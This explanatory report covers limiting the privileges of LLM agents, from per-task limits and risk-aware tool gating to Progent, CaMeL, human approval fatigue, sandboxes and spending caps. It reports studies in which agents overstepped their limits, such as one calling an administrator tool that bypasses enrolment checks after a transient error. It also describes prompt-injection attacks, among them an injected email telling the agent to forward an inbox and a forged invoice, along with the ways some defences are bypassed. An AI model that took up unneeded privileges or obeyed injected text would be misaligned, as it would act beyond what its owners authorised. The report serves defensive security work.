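*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. The paper acknowledges that this set is often unknown in advance, so a working system has to estimate it.

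For some agents, the limits are hard even to write down. A browser agent clicks and types, and a rule about clicks at certain places on the screen would mean very little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Posting a comment produces a recognisable message, whichever button the agent pressed.

### Limits per deployment, per task and per step

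The simplest limit is one the owner sets once, when installing the agent. It has to cover everything the agent will ever do, so it is too wide for almost any particular task. It also tends to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent broad read access because that is quick. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than intended. Skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a particular job, have a similar problem. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, had more privilege than the job needed.

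A limit set for each task can be much tighter. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose access is limited by ordinary software, based on a prediction of what the task will need. The software sets the limit before the agent reads any file or tool output, so an attacker's text arrives too late to raise it. If the agent delegates work to a helper agent, the helper's authority must come out of the same limit. Microsoft recommends something similar for companies, with a minimal basic role and extra rights that expire when the job is finished. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent. *CreepScope* (2026) similarly distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over an agent's lifetime. An agent can pass every check and still hold a permission long after the task that needed it.

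Limits per step go further by changing the available tools after every action, but the shop owner's assistant shows that this may add little safety. Suppose the owner asks it to summarise the night's mail and later to confirm an order with a supplier. The first three rows use the earlier figures for reading alone and for reading and sending together. The $1,000 in the last row is a guess at the cost if the supplier received other customers' records and agreed to delete them.

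| Limit | Worst outcome while summarising | Worst outcome while writing to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Per deployment: read and send | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Per task | $200 | $50,000 |
| Per step: read first, then send once | $200 | $50,000 |
| Per task, sending only to the supplier | $200 | $1,000 |

Limiting access per task instead of per deployment makes the summary safe. Limiting it per step adds no protection here, because the customers' records are still in the model's context when the sending tool becomes available, and an injected instruction can remain there too. Even if the assistant can send only one message, an attacker can use it to send the whole customer list, so restricting the recipient protects the second task far more.

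*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places where a limit can apply: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool the agent chose, what arguments the agent passes (such as a recipient, a file or an amount), how much data the tool returns to the model, and how much authority a helper agent receives. A limit on the data would also have helped the shop owner, since an assistant that sees only the supplier's messages has no customer records to leak.

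### Dropping to the rights of whoever wrote the text

The rule that David C passes on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, does not need an estimate of what the task requires. An owner can still combine it with one:

rights at a given moment = rights the task needs ∩ rights of everyone whose text the model has read

The symbol ∩ means that only rights found in all of these sets remain. If a customer who can see their own order on the shop's website writes to the shop, the assistant may look up that order while it handles the message, but not other customers' orders. An attacker who hijacks the assistant then can't do anything they couldn't already do themselves. If the message comes from a complete stranger, the assistant has hardly any rights while handling it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*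 reports the NCSC's advice that a model which processes email from outsiders should have no privileged tools.

This is the strictest of the rules, and it gets stricter as the agent reads text from more people. After reading a forwarded thread with replies from six people, the agent keeps only the rights that all six share. Once it has read the customer's message, it can't issue a refund unless customers can issue refunds to themselves, so another agent or a person has to take over. The software also has to know who wrote each piece of text. A company can often tell this for messages between employees with accounts, but not for a paragraph that somebody pasted from a web page.

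### Why the limit has to be outside the model

Written limits are an unreliable safeguard because a model only tends to obey them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare them with a protection built into computer processors. The processor can mark a region of memory as data, and it will then never run anything stored there as a program. If it respected the mark only 99 per cent of the time, attackers would look for the remaining 1 per cent, and nobody could build a secure system on it.

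Software outside the model can refuse a tool call regardless of what the model has read. However, many developers only restrict which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default they do not check whether each call is authorised. Without that check, an agent with a payment tool could pay anyone any amount. Microsoft advises every service an agent uses to recheck the agent's rights on each call rather than assume an earlier component has done so.

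Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model is the only safeguard in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. They connected agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing things like cloud machines, databases, files and email, inside a container that they could reset after an attack. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason. They paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, making 500 attacks for each model in each design.

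The agents came in two designs. In the first, the model chooses its next tool after seeing each result. In the second, the model writes a complete plan beforehand and uses it as a guide.

| Model | Attack success, choosing step by step | Attack success, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
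| **Average** | **90.55%** | **79.05%** |

Planning helped three of the four models and slightly hurt the fourth. When they planned first, the models were more likely to pause on attacks that would wreck infrastructure or destroy data, often with a request for confirmation. But nothing forced them to follow the plan. In CaMeL, by contrast, ordinary software runs the plan and keeps untrusted text from changing it.

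Zhang and colleagues tested agents with no defences switched on, and developers have since released models that resist injection much better, so the averages are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The averages do show how much an owner risks by giving a model broad access to real systems and relying on its judgement.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

A model may also use more privilege than its task needs when nobody is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 544 scenarios. In each, an agent has three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, any of which can do the whole task. Two language models and human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient. The first call to a low-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, while the high-privilege tools work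 immediately. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns, before it had tried all three low-privilege ones.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, called the ordinary enrolment tool and got a message saying that the service was briefly unreachable and to retry. It then called an administrator's tool that skips all enrolment checks. The student got the place, so a user who saw only the result would have had no reason to complain.

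Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Errors had a large effect even on the models with low rates. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was existing safety training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score on a separate test from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's use of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. A Mistral model's use of unnecessary privilege fell only slightly, from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. The tasks in these scenarios are harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful ones does not teach it to avoid privileges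 it doesn't need.

They also used the prompt to tell the agent to prefer the weakest sufficient tool and to retry before trying a stronger one. This helped at first, but the effect wore off once the weaker tools had failed a few times, which is when the instruction was most needed.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The models first learned from worked examples, then practised with a reward of 1 for finishing with low-privilege tools alone and −1 for using a stronger tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and the rate for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting fell to 18.9 per cent. Scores on general tests hardly changed. In both the practice scenarios and the test, low-privilege tools failed once and then worked, so part of the gain may come from learning that a retry will succeed.

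Even after this training, the models took unnecessary privileges in about a fifth to two-fifths of the scenarios. If the agent in the enrolment example had never had the administrator's tool, the rate would have been zero without any training. To withhold the tool, the owner would only have had to know that enrolling a student doesn't require it.

### Risk-aware causal gating, step by step

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a method called risk-aware causal gating, in which software decides at every step which tools to show the model, using a judgement about damage. The model can't call any other tools.

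Somebody first has to describe each tool. The description states what must be true before the tool can run, what becomes true afterwards, how risky the tool is, and what authorization it requires. Risk has three levels with fixed weights:

| Risk | Weight | Kind of tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | only reads, or changes nothing outside the agent's own work | search mail, read a file |
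| Medium | 1 | changes the user's own data in a way that is easy to reverse | write a draft, move a file |
| High | 4 | cannot be undone, is visible to outsiders, or moves money | send mail, delete a file, transfer funds |

Iyer and Babu chose a weight of 4 so that one high-risk action would count for more than two medium ones. A weight of 3 would also do this, and they report the same results with weights of 3 and 5 once they adjust the penalty described below to match. If two people disagree about a tool's level, it gets the higher of the two.

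The software then looks for a route from the present situation to the user's goal, where each tool makes the next one possible. It gives every route a score and takes the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × sum of the risk weights

The penalty λ represents how many extra steps the owner would accept to avoid a risk. Suppose an agent can reach a goal in one step with a high-risk tool or in six steps with low-risk tools. With λ at 0.5, the short route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the long one scores 6, so the agent takes the short route because its score is lower. With λ at 2, the short route scores 9, so the agent takes the long one. The two routes score the same when λ is 1.25.

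In the next step, the gate, the software takes the first tools on the chosen route and removes any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks its authorization. The authorization for sending mail is a confirmed recipient. If no tool is left, the software shows the least risky tool that could supply the missing authorization, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

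Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent first gets a search tool, then a reading tool, then a drafting tool. It gets the sending tool only after the recipient has been confirmed. If Dana's email contains an instruction to forward the thread to a stranger, the agent reads it while it has no tool for sending anything. If the user had asked only for a summary, the agent would never get the sending tool.

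### What the gate achieved

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated office tasks with 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked tempting before the agent was authorized to use it. They wrote three differently worded injections for each of those 80 tasks, for a total of 240 attacks. Instead of a language model, they used a simple program that obeys an injected instruction whenever it can see the right tool, which is the worst any real model could do.

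| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Weighted score per step | Injection success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 95.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All tools that could run now | 1.51 | 4.74 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
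| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The weighted score is the sum of the visible tools' weights. A score of 95 from 26 risky tools means 23 were high-risk and 3 were medium-risk. With gating at λ = 2, the agent saw a risky tool in fewer than one in five steps, and no injection succeeded.

The score is an average over all steps, so it is a poor guide to the worst outcome. Most of its drop, from 95 to 0.45, comes from showing the model only the next tool on a route, which doesn't depend on risk. Adding the risk weights and the gate lowers the score only to 0.34, but it also cuts injection success from a quarter to zero. Keyword matching removes more than nine-tenths of the weighted score but stops no attacks, because an attacker needs only one suitable tool.

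The row for λ = 0.5 has the lowest weighted score in the table because the agent failed at some of its work. The penalty was too small to make the agent take the longer, authorised route, so it tried a dangerous shortcut, which the gate blocked. Half of the tasks that required authorisation failed this way. An owner who judged the settings by exposure alone would pick λ = 0.5.

Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison between the last method without risk weights and their own, using seven commercial and open models. The figures were the same for every model, 0.25 without the gate and 0 with it. This uniformity is due more to the test than to the models, because in 20 of the 80 tasks the simpler method always shows a dangerous tool too early, and the test software forced the models to pick a tool where it could. The gate used about 17 per cent more text per task, mostly for the extra confirmation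 steps.

The study is a preprint, and Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves. The tools were simulated, and no independent benchmark has confirmed the results. The guarantee also holds only if text from outside can never create an authorization. When they let injected text mark a recipient as confirmed, attacks succeeded a quarter of the time, the same rate as without the gate.

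Some settings in the benchmark look permissive. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it. The deletion tool would still have to be on the route to the user's goal, but few owners would treat reading a message as permission to delete it.

The weights are also somewhat doubtful. Reading gets a 0, although reading mail ranked highest when the email assistant's tools were scored with equal weights. The scheme therefore treats a tool that an attacker can use to steal a password as harmless. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool can be safe alone but dangerous in combination with others, which a separate weight for each tool cannot capture.

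### Progent and its rules for arguments

The gate controls which tools the model sees but not how the model uses them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the week's to-do list in Alice's email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent finds it, and the task is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The model that writes the rules therefore proposes to allow reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. After the agent has looked up the account, a further change limits posts to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction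 to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending mail, so the system blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent then posts the summary.

An attacker could try to fool the model that writes the rules. Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another does not. A change that only removes access takes effect immediately, while a change that adds access needs approval from a person or a fixed setting.

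Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench, which covers areas including finance and self-driving cars. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful on ordinary tasks in both tests. On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of the changes to the rules needed approval.

Those results depend on who gives the approval. The solver can show that a change adds access, but not whether the user or an attacker prompted it. In the example, the request to read the inbox and post to Slack also came from an email, and it was legitimate only because the user had asked the agent to follow Alice's list. Automatically approving every request would let the attacker's through, while automatically refusing them all would have kept the agent from following Alice's list. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations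 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent covers only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attack that works through the agent's written answer.

Ji and colleagues also handle sequences of calls. In their system, SEAgent, every agent, tool and database carries a fixed label, and rules determine which paths information may take between them. They report that no attack succeeded in their tests and that the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. They assume the tools are trustworthy.

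### MiniScope and the problem of two minimums

MiniScope, which Jinhao Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, starts from existing permissions. Many online services use OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. Each permission is called a scope, and some scopes include others. Permission to manage a mailbox, for instance, includes permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses these relationships to find permissions that cover the agent's calls. Where several choices remain, it assigns each a penalty and calculates which has the lowest.

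Permissions need to be weighted by the damage they could allow because a task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. Suppose an agent has to get a report to a colleague. It could do this with permission to share files, or with permission to read the report and send mail. Neither set contains the other, and the agent couldn't do the task if any permission were removed from the set it was given. The 1975 principle of least privilege therefore doesn't determine which set to grant.

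The owner can choose between the tools by comparing the damage each could do. If the sharing tool works only within the company and mail can go anywhere, sharing has the lower D(P) and the owner should grant access to the sharing tool. If the sharing tool can make a whole folder public and the mail tool can write only to colleagues, mail is the better choice. A system that picks the permissions with the lowest scores will choose correctly only if the scores reflect possible damage, and somebody has to estimate them for each service.

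### What a correct limit leaves open

An attacker can still misuse a tool that the agent needs for its task. Suppose the business owner asks the assistant to pay the month's invoices. A per-task limit on access allows the payment tool because the task requires it, and the owner confirms its use. If one of the invoices is forged, the assistant may pay it with full authorization.

An attacker does not need to give the model an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that acts on data must let the data influence what it does. If an attacker changes the account number on a real invoice, the agent sends the money to the wrong account, even though it uses the right tool for the right task. A rule that allows payments only to accounts the owner has already approved would stop this fraud, but it would also block the first payment to every new supplier.

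The rules that limit a model's access can be wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a system which derives permissions from the wording of a request may grant too much access if the wording is ambiguous or someone has tampered with it. A person who labels tools by hand can rate a dangerous one as harmless. Reviewing permissions one at a time also misses some kinds of power. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve another agent's request to do so.

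For payments, a cap on the amount is easier to get right than a rule about who may receive them. With a $500 cap, a forged invoice may still go through, but the owner loses at most $500. A second cap on the day's total keeps an attacker from getting around the first by sending many invoices.

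## What is lost when access is withheld

A $500 cap on payments also stops the shop owner's assistant from paying a $600 electricity bill. Nearly every limit on an agent also blocks some useful work, and an owner who looked only at the damage prevented would end up with an assistant that can do nothing.

Some tasks become impossible. Without a sending tool, the assistant can't confirm a delivery date with a supplier. Other tasks fail even though the owner allowed everything they need, because the software hides or blocks a tool at the wrong moment. With risk-aware gating, for example, some tasks failed because the agent tried a risky shortcut, which the gate blocked, instead of taking the longer, authorised route. Limits that require approval take up the approver's attention. Somebody also has to write the rules and revise them when the work changes, which takes time even if nobody attacks.

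Benchmarks usually count completed tasks, so they capture the tasks that become impossible or fail when access is withheld. They mostly leave out the attention and rule-writing that withholding access requires from people.

### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, gives strong protection against prompt injection, but it has drawbacks that researchers have since measured several times. It divides the agent into two language models and ordinary software. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A quarantined model reads the emails, web pages and files, but it can't call any tools. The software runs the program, labels each value the quarantined model extracts, and checks every tool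 call against a set of policies before making it.

If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model tidy up the text, and emails the result to the boss's address. A stranger's calendar invitation may contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox, but the privileged model never receives it and no step in the program forwards anything. The stranger can still change the text the boss receives. The policies limit some of the remaining damage, for example by blocking emails that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

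*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests showed larger losses in task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and then on. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which also plans before it reads.

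| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, checks always on | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

With only the plan fixed, five attacks succeeded, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. The policy checks stopped those five but also cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. Whether the checks are worth using depends on what the five attacks could have done, which the percentages don't show. AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to get around CaMeL, so a determined attacker might have found more gaps in the version without checks. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide, about 27 percentage points either way for the 37.5 per cent figure.

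Randori avoids much of the loss because its planner can mark a particular source as trusted in advance, such as a bill the user has asked the agent to pay. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this trust. The user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The forged invoice would get past Randori in the same way.

The policies block so many tasks because ordinary work often depends on what outsiders write. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) gives the same reason for the tasks its own system could not complete on AgentDojo. In that test, the system treated files and calendars as trusted and everything from the web or email as untrusted.

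Fixing the plan can also lower performance by itself. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents with CaMeL's policies switched off. On AssetOpsBench, where agents look up and analyse data about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered every model's score, by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after it had seen a result. In several cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the fixed program continued without adjusting for the change.

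The problem grows when the agent works on a computer screen, where the planner has to foresee what might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

### Giving up generality

CaMeL still tries to be a general assistant. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that any general-purpose agent can give reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six designs for doing so, under the rule that untrusted text must never be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

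| Design | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | requests nobody foresaw | trigger an action on the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | the model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | extra steps after a surprise | change what goes into the planned calls |
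| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | free discussion across documents | get one document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | one model plans and another reads | plans that respond to the text | distort the extracted text |
| Code-then-execute | the model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | any step missing from the program | change the values the program handles |
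| Context-minimization | the software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | answers that fit the user's wording | influence the search made before the removal |

How much these losses matter depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness under a fixed plan, because the order of its actions rarely depends on what a stranger wrote. The plan only has to be flexible enough to cover requests such as telling all of the user's regular collaborators about a holiday.

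An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because without seeing a query's results it can't judge whether they answer the question and try another query if they don't. A coding agent loses the most. In the safest design considered, it sees other people's code only as a strictly formatted description, with method names of perhaps 30 characters, and never reads the explanations or examples that programmers rely on. These are judgements from ten case studies, not measurements, but they show why the same restriction can have almost no effect on one agent's usefulness and destroy another's.

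### When more tools make an agent worse

An agent with more tools can do more, up to a point, but several studies found that performance falls as the number of tools grows.

In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 on average in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 in scenarios with seven. Its score fell more, from 82.3 to 51.2, as the number of turns rose from one to seven. Scenarios with more tools may also be harder in other ways, so the tools may not have caused the whole drop. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), extra tools for operating a computer generally improved agents' results, but accuracy dropped sharply on tasks with many available tools. Those tasks were also more complex, so the number of tools may not explain the whole drop there either.

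Tests that enlarge the tool list itself are more informative. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites work by Kate and colleagues in which performance fell by 7 to 85 per cent in tests with 49 to 741 tools. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), which covers scientific problems, going from 100 to 500 tools didn't reliably help and sometimes made answers worse, because near-duplicates crowded out the right tool.

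Tool descriptions also take up space. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) mentions a setup in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the model had read any requests. It also found that giving a model 100 search results instead of 10 lowered its accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points and used ten times as many tokens.

Developers therefore often show the model only a selection of tools, but the selection can leave out the one the task needs. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* cites another test, with 527 tools, in which about half of the failures happened because the search didn't find the right tool.

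None of these studies measures damage. An agent that sees ten tools at a time but can search for 500 others is more accurate than one that sees them all at once, but a hijacker can still reach all of them. The studies do support removing permissions the agent never uses, since this does not stop it from completing any tasks, may improve its accuracy and can reduce the possible damage.

### Approval by a person

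An owner can have the agent ask before each use of a tool instead of withholding the tool. In theory, this keeps all of the agent's usefulness, adds a few seconds per request, and lets somebody see every risky action before it happens.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of requests. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates don't prove that the users were careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept those too. The important figure is the share of dangerous requests that people refuse.

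Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, and in each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

A reviewer who stops 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions lowers the expected damage by about a seventh. The reduction is closer to a twentieth against an attacker who waits until late in a long session. The worst outcome hardly changes, because a hijacked agent still reaches it whenever the reviewer clicks yes. An owner who estimates D(P) should therefore treat a tool behind routine approvals almost as if the agent could use it freely.

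The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also released the figures while replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in how they looked. But other evidence supports the idea that people approve out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

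*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource. It compares a safeguard that requires a person's approval five times with one that requires it hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is clicking yes automatically and lets the malicious one through, so the safeguard that requires more approvals does worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people supervising an agent are also trying to get their own work done.

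Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing approval for some shell commands by June 2026, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

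US government officials disagree about whether constant human approval is practical. MeriTalk (2026) reports that an adviser at Customs and Border Protection wants a person always involved, while a security lead at the Agriculture Department questioned whether agencies can keep someone at every step after staff cuts.

### Asking less often

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests by restricting where an agent can act. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers, and the agent doesn't need to ask permission within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use.

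A programmer who gets 100 requests a day and takes ten seconds over each spends about 17 minutes on them. Cutting the requests by 84 per cent reduces that to less than three minutes. The programmer may also give the remaining 16 requests more thought, although Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether this happens.

A sandbox needs to limit both an agent's connections and its access to files. Without the limit on connections, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read, and without the limit on files, it could change the settings that confine it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any outside connection can still leak data, and that one with permission to change a project can still damage its code. It also calls sandboxing high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

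Tracking where data comes from is another way to reduce approval requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents asked for approval only when a tool call broke a rule about data flow. They needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than a basic agent and completed as many tasks.

Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, uses a language model instead of a person to review an agent's actions. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It reviews actions much better than a tired person does, but it can still be wrong, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found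 that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

People probably review best when requests are few and easy to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been about quality rather than safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. A request to approve a payment could show the owner only the recipient and the amount. Reviewers can still miss an attack even then, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, an attacker can hide stolen data in an email as invisible characters.

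### Undo, delay and spending caps

An owner can also let the agent act but limit the harm it can do. Undo, delay and caps each improve a different property on which the email assistant's tools are scored.

| Measure | Property it improves | Harm that remains | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | reversibility | leaked secrets, messages already read | storing copies and testing that they restore |
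| Delay | speed of harm | anything nobody notices in time | late replies and payments |
| Cap | money or people affected | everything below the cap | large legitimate actions need a person |

*GoEX* (2024) proposed that people judge the results of an agent's actions afterwards instead of approving each action beforehand, as long as the actions can be undone or the damage confined. For example, if a mail service can't restore deleted messages, the software can save a copy of each one before deleting it. The user loses almost nothing by this and can recover from a mistaken deletion, provided the agent can't delete the copies too.

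Undoing an agent's actions works much less well outside the owner's systems. *Parallax* (2026) acknowledges that a sent email or a request to another company's service may be impossible to reverse, and recommends human approval for such actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) says that actions that change nothing in the world never need to be undone. That is right for correcting an agent's mistakes but not for theft, where reading a password can be the irreversible step.

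Few agent systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works, and fewer still can reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Careless undo can also do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which restoring agents to an earlier state led to double payments. Rewinding an agent can erase its record of a payment without reversing the payment itself.

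An outbox is a simple way to add a delay. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists a system called Cordon that holds an agent's outgoing actions until they pass a check. The shop owner could hold every message to a new address for an hour. Customers writing for the first time would wait a little longer for an answer, but the owner could cancel an attacker's message before it went out. This works only if the owner checks the outbox within the hour.

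Ordinary software enforces caps, so they work even when nobody is paying attention. If nobody notices an attack for three days, lowering the assistant's daily limit from $20,000 to $2,000 cuts the loss from $60,000 to $6,000. If the shop's bills seldom come to more than $2,000 in a day, the owner gives up very little. A cap on new recipients would similarly limit the damage from sending mail, but the software would also have to cap the size of messages, because a single message can carry a whole customer list.

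### Why few organisations start with permissions

Most organisations seem to accept the argument for limiting access without acting on it. In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, covered in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice.

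Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, says it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt work that the agent has just made easier. Organisations therefore plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but he says they rarely do. Help Net Security doesn't say who paid for the survey, but Illumio sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so it benefits if companies worry about excessive access.

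The gap may be smaller than the ranking suggests. Respondents could pick only two controls, and external containment, which also limits what an agent can reach, ranked near the top. Some respondents may have chosen it for much the same reason.

The explanation is still plausible, because writing rules takes effort now to prevent losses that may never come. Systems such as Progent and MiniScope automate part of the work, but people still have to decide which requests for more access to grant or how dangerous each permission is. A permission set in advance may also not suit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. The paper studies whether people without a software background can write reusable rules in plain language.

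Another survey, of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms, shows the effect of postponing the rules. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. Jason Meller of 1Password, the company that ran the survey, concludes that people will do the secure thing only if it is also the easy thing. 1Password has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is building a product that issues credentials to agents. Nandakumara suggests an easier approach, which is to start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would most harm the organisation, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and block the rest.

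### Should the assistant send mail?

An owner can put the costs and benefits into one calculation. All of the figures here are invented except one. Suppose that sending mail would save the shop owner five minutes on each of 200 tasks a month, and that the owner's time is worth $40 an hour:

200 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or about 16.7 hours

16.7 hours × $40 = about $667 a month

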